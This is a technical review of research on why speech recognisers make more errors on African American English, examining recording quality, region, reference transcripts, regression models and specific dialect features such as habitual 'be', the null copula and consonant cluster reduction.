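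The makers of a documentary about Princeville interviewed residents about everyday topics, much as CORAAL's interviewers did, but with professional equipment. On 316 utterances by Black residents in the film, Whisper's error rate was 29.3%, about half its 56% rate on the Princeville interviews in CORAAL. If the recording were the only difference, CORAAL's cassettes would account for about 27 of those 56 percentage points, and Whisper would transcribe people from Princeville nearly as well as people from Georgia.

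That probably overstates the effect of the tape. The film and the corpus feature different people, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how much AAE they use. People may also speak more carefully in front of a camera, and film editors tend to choose passages an audience can follow. Li and colleagues say future studies should look at speaking style. The film does show that Whisper can transcribe some Princeville residents much better than its score on the corpus suggests.

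The language of the Princeville interviews is also different. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the transcripts from each site and measured its perplexity, or how poorly it predicted each character, on the other sites' transcripts. Models trained on other sites had perplexities of 9.0 to 13.8 on the Princeville transcripts, but only 6.7 to 7.8 on those from the Lower East Side. The models used only text, so tape hiss can't have raised these figures directly. Some of the difference may come from local names and talk about the hurricane, but the difference is also consistent with the audit, where Princeville had by far the highest dialect density.

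Confounding by provenance can therefore arise within CORAAL as well as between CORAAL and another corpus. Recording quality is a confounder in CORAAL because it affects the error rate, varies with dialect from site to site, and isn't part of how dialect causes errors, since an interviewee's dialect doesn't determine which recorder is used.

Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker had both said. This holds the words constant but doesn't rule out differences in recording quality, because the phrases came from the same recordings as the rest of the audit. Any phrase from Princeville, for example, still came from a cassette.

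CORAAL's Washington interviews give some idea of the effect of tape alone, because some were taped and others were recorded digitally. On whole interviews, Whisper's error rate was only 2.3 points higher on the 1960s tapes than on the 2010s digital recordings. The comparison isn't clean, since the two sets of speakers were recorded half a century apart and those on the tapes are mostly younger. When Li and colleagues tested single utterances, recognition was also considerably worse on the older interviews than at most other sites. Still, the difference on whole interviews is far smaller than the difference between the Princeville cassettes and the film.

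The audit's Washington interviews were recorded digitally, but their median error rate was still about twice Humboldt County's. Rochester's interviews were also digital. Tape can explain part of Princeville's error rate, but not why the systems did so much worse in Washington than in Rochester or California.

Koenecke and colleagues thought differences in equipment were unlikely to affect their main results. The Washington figures support this view for tape recordings, but they don't establish that CORAAL's digital recordings were as clear as the Californian ones. Digital recordings can also be poor, as those from the Lower East Side show.

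### Region

White people in North Carolina and California speak differently. All of the audit's Black speakers lived in the East, so a recogniser that did worse on eastern speech in general would make more errors on their speech even if it had no trouble with AAE.

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged this and gave two reasons to think that AAE was responsible. One was that error rates were similar in Sacramento and Humboldt County, although one is a city, the other is rural, and speech varies across California. This is weak evidence, because comparing two places in the same state doesn't show how the systems would have handled a white speaker from Washington, D.C.

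Their other reason was that error rates rose with dialect density. This reason is stronger because it compares Black speakers in the East with each other and doesn't involve California. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.74 across the 150 snippets. However, a third of those snippets came from Princeville, where dense dialect coincides with cassette recording, so some of the correlation may be due to the tape.

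Chang and colleagues also repeated the comparison using the audit's CORAAL sites but replacing its white Californians with speakers from the Nationwide Speech Project, which had interviewed ten young white people from each of six American dialect regions. They built recognisers from four models, including wav2vec 2.0, that had been trained on untranscribed recordings. The average error rates were 44.3% on CORAAL and 31.8% on the white speakers, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

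Regions differed by up to 7 points among the white speakers and 6.2 points within CORAAL. Even if region had put the Black speakers at a 7-point disadvantage, more than 5 points of the gap would remain. A disadvantage that large is unlikely, because the white speakers came from all over the country.

Region is less of a problem in this comparison, but recording quality is more of one, because the Nationwide Speech Project recorded its speakers in a sound-attenuated booth. Chang and colleagues measured recording quality with two programs that estimate how listeners would rate it from 1 to 5. After matching, the CORAAL recordings scored 3.45 on the first program and 2.29 on the second, while the white speakers' recordings scored 3.66 and 3.00. Some of the 12.5-point gap could therefore be due to recording quality.

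When one research project uses the same equipment to record Black and white speakers who grew up in the same area, neither regional accent nor the microphone can easily explain a gap between them. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in Washington State in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* and found more errors for Black speakers, though with only four people in each group.

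The gap may also be smaller in a same-region comparison because Black and white residents share features of pronunciation that the recogniser handles badly in both groups. That smaller gap would correctly measure racial disparity within the area, but it would understate how much harder AAE is to recognise than mainstream US English.

### The reference transcript

A system's WER also depends on how the transcriber wrote the reference transcript. Verbatim transcripts keep fillers, false starts and repetitions, while edited ones remove some of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says "on the on the rise", which a system transcribes as "on the rise". The system's WER is 40% against a verbatim reference, because it deleted two of the five words, but 0% against an edited reference that omits the repetition.

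Heuser and colleagues measured how much such choices affect WER. They compared their four human transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL with transcripts from two recognisers, Whisper and a system from the transcription company Rev. Each recogniser's WER could change by about 5 points depending on which human transcript they scored it against.

They then used automatic tests to sort the differences between transcripts by type. The largest category was verbatim style, meaning fillers, restarts and repetitions. AAE grammar came second, and contractions and reduced forms such as "gonna" accounted for very little. Whisper left out more of what people said than Rev's system did, so scoring against a verbatim reference like CORAAL's penalizes it more.

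Many of these errors do little harm to the meaning. Li and colleagues used a language model to turn each utterance and its transcript into vectors, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings. Of the 766 utterances on which Whisper had a WER above 80%, 247 had output that was still at least moderately similar in meaning to the reference.

A 5-point swing is nearly a third of the audit's 16-point gap. But a transcription style that affects both groups equally wouldn't create a gap between them, and Koenecke and colleagues removed fillers from both sets of transcripts. Heuser and colleagues studied only AAE, so their results don't show whether the choice of reference transcript matters less for white speakers.

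Grammar is a more likely source of bias, because edits to it affect the groups differently. Suppose someone says "she happy". One system outputs exactly that, while another outputs "she's happy". Their scores depend entirely on the reference:

| Reference | Output "she happy" | Output "she's happy" |
|---|---|---|
| "she happy", as spoken | 0% | 50% |
| "she's happy", edited | 50% | 0% |

In both 50% cases, the scoring software counts one substitution in a reference of two words. If it expands contractions first, the edited reference becomes "she is happy", and the output "she happy" has one deletion in three words, an error rate of 33%.

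CORAAL's transcripts follow the first row, so adding the missing "is" counts as an error. Mainstream speakers rarely leave the word out, so this error mostly affects people who speak AAE. Whether it should count depends on the transcript's purpose. A linguist studying the null copula needs "she happy", but someone dictating a formal letter may prefer "she's happy".

However, this can explain very little of the 2020 gap. The audit's snippets averaged 47 words, with one grammatical feature of AAE for every two snippets. Even if every system had changed every such feature to mainstream grammar, making one error each time, this would have added only about one error per hundred words. A missing "is" may also cause a system to mishear the words around it, but those would be real errors under either style of reference transcript.

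For pronunciation, CORAAL's rule has the opposite effect. The transcripts use standard spelling, so a system that writes "tes" when the speaker said "tes" is marked wrong. In an informal look at their results, Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often did this, while Whisper more often wrote the standard form or a different word. Chang and colleagues counted 207 cases of "an" for "and" and 69 of "dat" for "that" across their four models. Most people dictating a message would also consider "dat" a mistake, but the rule could still add noticeably to the gap for systems that spell words as they sound, because the audit's speakers used about seven times as many pronunciation features as grammatical ones. It matters much less for commercial systems, which normally output standard spellings.

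Heuser and colleagues conclude that one reference transcript may not be enough to judge a system. Scoring against both a verbatim and an edited transcript would show how much of a gap depends on transcription style. For AAE, researchers would also need a version that accepts either "she happy" or "she's happy", to tell a change in grammar from a misheard word.

### Separating the effects with regression

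Unlike the matching in the audit, a regression model can keep all the snippets and estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Liu, Veliche and Peng, of Facebook's AI division (now part of Meta), proposed a version designed for speech recognition in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021). For utterance j by speaker i, the model is:

errors(i, j) ~ Poisson(λ(i, j))

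log λ(i, j) = log N(i, j) + μ(group of i) + r(i) + θ · x(i, j)

Here λ is the expected number of errors and N is the number of words in the reference. The Poisson distribution is a standard model for counts, and it suits word errors because, like WER, it has no upper limit.

The other terms separate the possible causes. The group effect, μ, is what the researcher wants to estimate. The speaker effect, r, accounts for some people being harder to transcribe than others in the same group. The model treats these effects as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and estimates from the data how widely they vary. The term x contains any other factors the researcher wants to hold constant, such as age, gender or recording medium, and θ gives their effects. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines fixed effects, such as the group's, with random ones,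 such as the speakers'.

Since the model works with logarithms, each effect multiplies the error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 19 errors per hundred words on white speakers in digital recordings. Suppose also that it makes 1.5 times as many on Black speakers under the same conditions, and that tape multiplies anyone's errors by 1.3. For a 20-word utterance, the expected numbers of errors are:

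| Speaker | Digital | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Black | 5.7 | 7.4 |

A researcher who compared Black speakers on tape with white speakers in digital recordings would find a ratio of 7.4 to 3.8, or about 1.95, and might attribute the whole difference to the speakers' group. With enough data from at least three of the four cells, the model could recover the factors of 1.5 and 1.3 separately.

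Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the two groups had the same true error rate. They added a confounder that raised errors by about 11%, and applied it to 90% of the utterances in one group and 10% in the other. A simple comparison of error rates gave a statistically significant difference in 83.3% of a thousand simulations. The regression, which included the confounder, gave a significant difference in 5.1%, about what chance should produce.

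A large number of utterances from a small number of people can also mislead if the analysis ignores differences between speakers. In another simulation, each group had 5,000 utterances from 100 speakers, some of whom were much harder to recognise than others. The simple comparison treated the utterances as independent and found a false difference 42.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the regression.

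The same thing happened with real recordings. Liu and colleagues compared men and women in two test sets from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The simple method found that men's error rate was significantly lower than women's on the set with clearer speech (0.86 times the women's rate) and significantly higher on the set with more difficult speech (1.34 times). With only 40 speakers in one set and 33 in the other, a few unusual speakers could easily have produced both results. The regression found no significant difference in either set.

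Regression can only separate factors that vary independently to some extent. In the audit, every Black speaker came from CORAAL and every white speaker from Voices of California, so no statistical model can show whether a difference comes from the group or the corpus. Within CORAAL, the model could compare cassettes with digital recordings only by comparing Princeville with other places, where people also speak differently.

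The model must also include the right factors. Mojarad and Tang used mixed-effects regression to study the null copula in all eight CORAAL components, with a term for each speaker but none for the component. In one of their datasets, most of the utterances that kept "is" or "are" came from the newer, digital Washington interviews, while those that dropped the verb came from across the corpus, including its tapes. They acknowledge that part of the effect they found for the null copula may be due to where the recordings came from.

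### What remains of the gap

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by recording both groups in the same way. Veliche, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), where 593 Americans recorded voice commands on mobile devices. Their Poisson model still showed significantly more errors for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The reference transcripts had an error rate of only about 1.5%, so disagreements between transcribers are unlikely to explain the gap. Participants' phones and surroundings may still have differed, but a single project recorded everyone.

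A racial gap therefore remains when the recordings come from a single source, but its size in the 2020 audit is less certain. Weighting each site's median error rate by its number of speakers gives an average of about 31% for the three CORAAL sites and about 16% for the two Californian sites. Leaving out Princeville, to gauge the effect of the cassettes, lowers the CORAAL average to about 28% and the gap from 15 points to 12.

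This estimate is rough because it uses medians and counts speakers rather than snippets. Excluding the cassette recordings also excludes the speakers who used the most AAE, so the cassettes themselves probably account for less than 3 points of the gap. Most of the gap comes from digital recordings, where the remaining differences in microphones and region could have made it larger or smaller.

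## Do the errors come from how words sound or from which words are used?

AAE differs from mainstream US English in vocabulary, grammar and sound, and any of these could cause the errors. The cause affects what developers should do, because more AAE text would help a recogniser with unfamiliar words and grammar, but only recordings can help it with unfamiliar sounds.

If vocabulary is the cause, Black speakers should use more words that a recogniser can't output, perhaps including "finna". If grammar is the cause, their sentences should be harder for a language model to predict, and the gap should disappear when Black and white speakers say exactly the same thing. If sound is the cause, the gap should persist even then. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Feng, Kudina and colleagues, 2021), a study of a Dutch recogniser, similarly attributes mismatches with the language model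 to unusual wording, and mismatches with the acoustic model to unusual articulation or speaking rate. More than one explanation can be true, and the 2020 audit tested all three.

### Vocabulary

Koenecke and colleagues didn't have the systems' vocabularies, so they reconstructed them from the output. For each system, they listed every distinct word that appeared anywhere in its transcripts of Black or white speakers. Google's list had 8,852 words. They then checked how many of the words in the human transcripts, counting repeats, were on the list:

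| | Words spoken | On Google's list | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 104,486 | 103,142 (98.7%) | 1,344 |
| White speakers | 98,653 | 97,260 (98.6%) | 1,393 |

The other four systems' lists also covered 98% to 99% of the words. Even if every missing word had caused two errors, this would have added fewer than three errors per hundred words for either group and would not have widened the gap between them.

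The lists understate the systems' vocabularies, because a system may be able to output many words that nobody in the sample said. But a word counts as part of a system's vocabulary if the system produced it even once, even if that was by mistake or only for a white speaker. The 98.7% therefore shows that Google's system could write nearly all of these words, but not that it recognised them when Black speakers said them.

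Because the test counts every occurrence of a word, it mostly measures common words such as "the" and "and". If a system couldn't output "finna" and the Black speakers had said it 20 times, their coverage would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. Yet a rare word can be the most important one in a sentence. For example, a taxi service that got only the street name wrong could send the car to the wrong street. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on US street names spoken by Americans from varied language backgrounds and found an average error rate of 44%.

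Recognisers that build words from letters or word pieces can in principle output any word, so a word no longer has to be in a dictionary to be recognised. They can still get a rare word wrong because they assign a higher probability to a more common one.

### Grammar

The companies' language models weren't readily available either, so Koenecke and colleagues used three public ones and calculated the average perplexity of each group's snippets:

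| Language model | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

Lower perplexity means more predictable text, so on this measure the Black speakers' snippets should have been easier to transcribe. But when the team took five phrases with a null copula and put the missing verb back, GPT-2's perplexity fell every time:

| Phrase as spoken | As spoken | With the verb added |
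|---|---|---|
| He a pastor | 305 | 67 |
| We going to the arc | 190 | 88 |
| We able to fight for the cause | 54 | 51 |
| Where they from? | 570 | 20 |
| Have you decided what you going to sing? | 106 | 25 |

The two results are compatible because perplexity is an average. With Pᵢ as the probability of word i given all the earlier words, we can rewrite its formula as:

perplexity = (1/P₂ × 1/P₃ × … × 1/P_N)^(1 / (N − 1))

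Perplexity is a geometric mean, so one improbable word matters less as the text gets longer. Suppose a missing "is" makes the next word 20 times less likely and changes nothing else. In a three-word phrase, this multiplies the perplexity by the square root of 20, or about 4.5, which is roughly enough to raise it from 67 to 305. In a snippet of 47 words, the audit's average, the multiplier is the 46th root of 20, or about 1.07. That would raise a perplexity of 45 only to 48, and snippets had on average just half a grammatical feature of AAE each.

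Differences in vocabulary can easily outweigh an effect this small. The Black speakers used 5,651 distinct words and the white speakers 6,280, and a smaller vocabulary makes the next word easier to guess. Koenecke and colleagues also calculated perplexity with a model that ignores context and uses only how often each word occurs. Perplexity was 386 for Black speakers and 452 for white speakers, a difference of 15%, compared with 18% under GPT-2. Much of the Black speakers' apparent advantage may therefore come from repeating words more often.

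Perplexity also doesn't account for competition between possible transcripts. A recogniser has to choose among word sequences that fit roughly the same sounds. For example, "he a pastor" sounds similar to "he's a pastor", which is more probable. Even if the rest of the snippet is predictable, that doesn't help the recogniser much in choosing between them.

Later studies have found more errors around particular grammatical constructions. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) found more errors around habitual "be", and Mojarad and Tang associate the null copula with an increase of about 10 to 14 points in an utterance's error rate. But such constructions were too rare in the audit to explain more than a small part of its 16-point gap, even if each one had caused two errors.

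### Identical phrases

The audit's test of sound used 206 pairs of phrases with identical wording, each five to eight words long. One speaker in each pair was Black and the other white, and they were of the same gender and about the same age. All five systems made more errors on the Black speakers' versions:

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 points |
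| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 points |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 points |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 points |

Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap on these phrases as "equally large", which is true of the relative gap. The average error rates were about 19% and 10%, a ratio of 2.0, compared with 1.8 in the full sample. But the absolute gap was 10 points, down from 16 in the full sample. Error rates for both groups were about half their usual level, probably because phrases like "and then a lot of the" consist of very common words. The other six points of the full gap could come from differences in wording, or just from the rest of the material being harder to transcribe.

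The two versions of each phrase contain the same words in the same order, so vocabulary and grammar within the phrase cannot explain the gap. Pronunciation, rhythm, pitch or recording conditions could. Li and colleagues found that both recording conditions and how people speak vary between CORAAL's sites. If the systems processed the phrases as part of longer snippets, the surrounding words may also have had some effect.

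The choice of phrases also limits what the test shows about grammar. The team used only phrases that both a Black speaker and a white speaker had said, which excludes most of the constructions that distinguish AAE. "He a pastor", for example, is unlikely to have a match among white Californians. The test is good evidence that a gap can arise without any difference in grammar, but it doesn't measure how much grammatical differences add to the gap.

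### Rhythm and timing

Two people can pronounce the same consonants and vowels but time them differently. Lai and Holliday (2023) examined timing in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* by having 20 Black high school students who spoke AAE and 19 white speakers read the same paragraph aloud. A commercial Deepgram recogniser had an error rate about 8 percentage points higher on the AAE speakers.

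One of their measures was how much the length of vowels varied within a phrase, adjusted for speaking rate:

VarcoV = 100 × (standard deviation of vowel durations) / (mean vowel duration)

VarcoV is higher when a speaker draws out some vowels and clips others. Phrases with a higher VarcoV had more errors among the AAE speakers, but tended to have fewer among the white speakers.

This doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because the AAE speakers' VarcoV was lower on average, by about 6.5. If varied vowel lengths caused their errors, having less variation should have helped them. Timing may help to explain which of the AAE speakers' phrases a recogniser gets wrong, but the effect looks modest. The article gives an R² of 0.45 for the model that combines VarcoV with speaker group, but its F statistic of 16.2, on 3 and 488 degrees of freedom, implies that the model explains only about 9%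 of the variation in error rates. The groups also differed in age and recording conditions. The AAE speakers were students aged 15 to 19, recorded at school, while the white speakers were aged 19 to 61 and recorded over the internet.

In *Rhythm and the role of rhythmic variation in speech recognition* (2024), a follow-up on AAE speakers, Lai and Holliday again found more errors where vowel length varied more, and also where vowels took up less of the phrase. They suggest that this timing comes partly from weakened unstressed vowels and from pronouncing the vowel in "time" as a single sound, closer to "tahm". If so, the errors may come from how the vowels themselves sound, and the timing may only be a by-product of that pronunciation.

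Artificially changing the timing of a recording avoids this problem, since the speaker and the words stay the same. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) reports such an experiment with Whisper, on sentences containing easily confused words. Stretching the speech throughout cut the error rate on those words from 21.4% to 16.4%. The improvement was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043, in sentences with one such word), and the experiment didn't compare dialects, but it suggests that timing alone can affect a modern recogniser. The role of pitch is less clear, because Lai and Holliday's measures cover only timing.

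### Sound and wording in end-to-end systems

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models. An end-to-end network has no separate acoustic model, so finding out whether a mistake came from the sound or from the surrounding words wouldn't identify a part that a developer could retrain or replace.

Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how much recognisers benefit from predictable wording without needing to separate their parts. They grouped utterances by how predictable the text was, added different amounts of noise to the recordings, and fitted this equation:

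error rate on predictable text = (error rate on unpredictable text)^k

The error rates here are fractions between 0 and 1. If k is 1, predictable wording doesn't help at all. If k is 1.5, a system with a 50% error rate on unpredictable text has an error rate of about 35% (0.5^1.5) on predictable text.

On clearly recorded audiobooks, k for the most versus the least predictable groups was 1.57 for the larger version of wav2vec 2.0, which had no separate language model, and 1.31 to 1.42 for three traditional systems that had one. A network that seems purely acoustic can therefore make considerable use of context. On CORAAL, however, one of the traditional systems had a slightly higher k than either version of wav2vec 2.0.

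Averaged over five systems, k rose from 1.40 on these audiobooks to 1.53 on CORAAL's Rochester interviews and 1.67 on its Princeville interviews. Robertson and colleagues had expected k to fall towards 1 if the wording was a poor match for what the systems had learned. Error rates also differed greatly between the three sets of recordings when utterances were similarly predictable. In the most predictable group, the larger wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 1.5% on audiobooks, 14.6% in Rochester and 37.8% in Princeville. Highly predictable utterances made up 24% of the Princeville speech and 18% of the Rochester speech, although Princeville had a much higher dialect density.

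They conclude that the failures on AAE are mostly acoustic, which fits the audit's result. But they compared people reading books aloud with people talking in interviews, some of which were recorded on cassette, so "acoustic" here includes casual speech and tape hiss as well as dialect.

Adding a language model to an end-to-end system also tests how far better word prediction can make up for unfamiliar sounds. Mojarad and Tang (2025) did this in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, using wav2vec 2.0 on CORAAL's 1960s Washington interviews. Among words that speakers often shorten, such as "test" and words ending in "-ing", the language model cut the number the system got wrong from 12,734 to 8,283. Errors in which the system wrote a real or invented word that differed from the correct one by just one sound fell from 1,006 to 277.

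The language model reduced errors overall, but consonant cluster reduction was still associated with a higher error rate. Dropping the consonant was associated with an error rate 2.6 points higher without the language model and 3.1 points higher with it. The researchers had trained the language model on transcripts that included the same interviews, which should have helped it predict the speakers' words.

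Stronger expectations could also do harm by leading a system to "correct" AAE grammar. Ginjala and colleagues found that recognisers with LLM decoders did not amplify racial bias, but they tested this on recordings made from shared prompts, which probably contained little AAE grammar.

When developers fine-tune an end-to-end network on AAE recordings and their transcripts, it can learn the dialect's sounds and its wording at the same time, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show which of the two had caused the errors. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) nevertheless attributes an improvement after training on AAE recordings to better acoustic modelling "and not just text prediction". Mojarad and Tang propose comparing otherwise matched systems with and without an external language model. If expectations about mainstream English are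 responsible, the systems with the external model should more often change "tes" to "test" and "she happy" to "she's happy".

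## Which features of African American English are misrecognised?

The audit's identical-phrase test showed that sound alone can produce a gap, but it didn't show which sounds cause it, and it left out most AAE grammar. Other studies have looked at individual features, often by comparing AAE speech that contains a feature with AAE speech that doesn't. These samples are usually more alike than speech from Black and white speakers in different collections.

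### Habitual "be"

Habitual "be" sounds much like any other "be", so if a recogniser gets it wrong more often, the grammar around it is probably the reason. A recogniser might turn "I be in my office by 7:30", which describes a habit, into "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which describes a plan for one day.

For *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, the linguists Joshua Martin and Kevin Tang found 376 cases of habitual "be" in CORAAL and 2,974 of other kinds. They ran the audio through Google's commercial recogniser and DeepSpeech, an open-source one. Each "be" went in twice, once in a short utterance between pauses and once in the speaker's whole turn. They counted it as correct only if the output preserved its grammatical role, so "I'll be" for "I be" was a mistake. These are the shares they counted as correct:

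| | Google, utterance | Google, whole turn | DeepSpeech, utterance | DeepSpeech, whole turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other "be" | 72% | 77% | 39% | 49% |
| Habitual "be" | 33% | 29% | 8% | 15% |

Both systems did far worse on habitual "be" than on ordinary "be", even after adjustment for speech rate, background noise, the amount of context and the individual speaker. Google's system improved on ordinary "be" when given the whole turn, but got slightly worse on habitual "be". We would expect this if the system relied on mainstream grammar, because more context would give that grammar more influence. But the drop was only about 16 examples.

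The words next to habitual "be" also had more errors. In single utterances, Google's WER on the words before it was 55%, compared with 37% for the words before other kinds of "be". For the words after it, the figures were 48% and 35%. Martin and Tang suggest a "domino effect", in which one wrong word makes the next more likely to be wrong. If a system mishears "melting" in "melting ice" as "cooking", for example, "rice" becomes a better continuation than "ice".

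Errors on "be" and on neighbouring words tended to occur together. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, since mumbled speech could cause errors on several words at once. The scoring rule also creates some of the overlap, because transcribing "I be" as "I'll be" counts as an error on both words.

Habitual "be" is rare, however. The 376 cases came from more than 105 hours of recordings, which is fewer than four an hour.

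### Pronunciation features

*Uneven success* (Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew, 2022) studied pronunciation in recordings from Washington State. The speakers were African American, white, Mexican American (Chicanx) and Yakama, a Native American people. The researchers used CLOx, a transcription tool for linguists that is built on Microsoft's recogniser. The 18 pronunciation features they coded accounted for 20% of the recogniser's errors across the four groups.

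Wassink (2021) had presented earlier results, in a talk with the same title, from 16 people who chatted, played word games and read a fable aloud. Only three of them were African American. The rate of coded errors per hundred words was 3.6 for the African American speakers, 1.6 for the white speakers, 6.3 for the Yakama speakers and 6.6 for the Mexican American speakers.

The talk also broke down the African American speakers' errors by type. The 15 features on its chart, including dropped consonants and th-stopping, accounted for only about 7% of the errors. Another 28% involved sound but fitted none of the named features, and 12% were proper names. These percentages are rough because they come from three speakers, but they suggest that well-known dialect features don't account for many of the sound-related errors.

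Mojarad and Tang's 2025 study of CORAAL's 1960s Washington interviews had a larger sample. It covered consonant clusters and the pronunciation of "-ing" as "-in", as in "walkin". WER was 4 points higher with the "-in" pronunciation when wav2vec 2.0 had no separate language model, and 3 points higher when it had one. Cluster reduction had similar effects, of about 3 points.

Dropping a sound can make a word harder to recognise because short words have more neighbours, or words that differ from them by one sound. "Tes", for example, has 21 in English, including "guess" and "ten". But even without a language model, only about 8% of the system's errors on these words were neighbours, so confusion between similar words can't be the main problem.

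Scott and colleagues returned to the Washington State recordings with four commercial systems, which they tested in 2022. The recordings are part of the Pacific Northwest English corpus, a collection of interviews and reading tasks from 112 long-term residents. The team chose four speakers from each of four ethnic groups and used a task in which people read words in a fixed phrase, "write ___ today". The error rates were:

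| System | African American | White | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The team then checked which errors coincided with any of eleven pronunciation features. Two vowel features stood out for the African American speakers. One was pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently, which many people in the western United States don't do. The other was pronouncing "pin" and "pen" the same. The team concluded that bias comes mainly from how systems model sounds "rather than lexical or syntactic factors".

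The evidence for this is thin. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the African American speakers, six coincided with the "cot" and "caught" feature and four with the "pin" and "pen" feature. Of its 1,218 errors on the white speakers, five coincided with the first feature and one with the second. The task also couldn't have revealed a problem with grammar, because the fixed phrase left no room for grammatical variation.

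The team's second argument was that error rates fell by 42% to 54% when they scored individual sounds instead of whole words. But scoring by sound gives partial credit for near misses, so it would probably lower the error rate whatever had caused the errors.

On this task, the white speakers reduced consonant clusters slightly more often than the African American speakers, 8.75 times per person compared with 8. In *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors*, the thesis behind the article, Scott (2023) found a stronger link between cluster reduction and errors for white and Yakama speakers than for African American speakers. So a feature that both groups use about equally often can cause errors without contributing much to a racial gap.

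### What a recogniser retains of a dropped consonant

When a speaker says "wen" for "went", the network might lose the information that the "t" is missing, or it might keep some of that information and still write the wrong word. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) investigates these possibilities in two models. A speech encoder processes sound in a series of layers, and each layer represents every 20 milliseconds of audio as a list of numbers. Mojarad and Tang trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from these numbers. If a probe succeeds, the layer must contain that information in some form.

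The study used 6,760 words from CORAAL's Washington and Detroit interviews. In the first test, probes classified whether the speaker had pronounced or dropped the final consonant. They were right about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes also did well when they received only the consonant before the final one, so its sound seems to differ depending on what follows.

The second test used words ending in "nt" and "nd". The researchers trained a probe on only the "n" from words whose last consonant the speaker had dropped, and tested it on fully pronounced words. At the best layer, the probe distinguished "nt" from "nd" about 93% of the time for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper. When they shuffled the labels as a check, accuracy fell to roughly 50%. They concluded that the models represent a reduced cluster as a variant of the full one, not simply as a missing sound.

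Another possible explanation is that a probe learned which words end in "nt", without detecting any trace of a "t". The encoder processes the whole utterance, so its numbers for the "n" in "went" may partly identify the word. Mojarad and Tang kept the training and test speakers separate, but they don't describe doing the same for words.

In either case, the encoder had information that would help recover the right word. The study doesn't show why recognisers still get such words wrong, because it didn't compare the probes' results with the models' transcripts.

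### Cluster reduction and the null copula

The most detailed study of single features is Mojarad and Tang's from November 2026, which asked whether a pronunciation feature and a grammatical one do more damage together than separately. It used 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers across all eight CORAAL components. Each utterance contained a word ending in a two-consonant cluster, a place for "is" or "are", or both:

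| Contents of the utterance | Utterances | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster only | 4,891 | Final consonant kept or dropped |
| A place for "is" or "are" only | 2,706 | Verb present or missing |
| Both | 2,439 | All four combinations |

They tested five systems: two versions of Kaldi (a traditional recogniser), two sizes of wav2vec 2.0, and the smallest English version of Whisper. Each system transcribed at least 30 seconds of audio around the utterance, so it had some context.

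The first experiment examined clusters alone and the second the null copula alone. The results are below, with the effects on WER in percentage points:

| System | Overall WER | Odds ratio for the cluster word | WER added by cluster reduction | WER added by null copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4% | 2.14 | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 2.16 | 0.6 | 13.6 |
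| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | 1.93 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | 1.56 | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| Whisper, tiny | 28.5% | 1.23 | 2.7 | 11.7 |

The odds ratio compares a system's odds of recognising words like "test" when speakers pronounce them in full with its odds when they drop the last consonant. The odds are the number of words the system gets right for each one it gets wrong. If it gets 60% of the shortened words right, the odds are 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.16, the odds for fully pronounced words are 3.24, or about 76% right.

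Cluster reduction therefore made the word itself harder for all five systems to transcribe. Its effect on the whole utterance was at most 3.2 points and was statistically significant in only three systems. Those figures count an utterance more than once if it has several clusters. When the researchers counted each utterance once, only the large wav2vec 2.0 model showed a clear effect, of 2.9 points.

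The null copula had a much larger effect, between 9.7 and 13.6 points, and it was highly significant in every system. One extra error in an eight-word utterance adds 12.5 points, so if the utterances were about that long, the effect is roughly what we would expect if each missing verb led to one more mistake. The mistake might be an added "is" or a misheard neighbouring word, but the researchers didn't check what the systems wrote where the verb was missing.

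### Do the two effects compound?

The third and fourth experiments used the utterances with both a cluster and a place for "is" or "are". A domino effect could make the combination worse than the sum of its parts, because an error on "test" would remove context that the system needs to handle a missing "is". In simplified form, the model for the third experiment is:

WER = baseline + a × (cluster reduced) + b × (verb missing) + c × (both)

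Each bracket is 1 if its description fits the utterance and 0 otherwise. If c is zero, the combined effect is the sum of the two separate effects, and if c is positive, it is larger than that sum.

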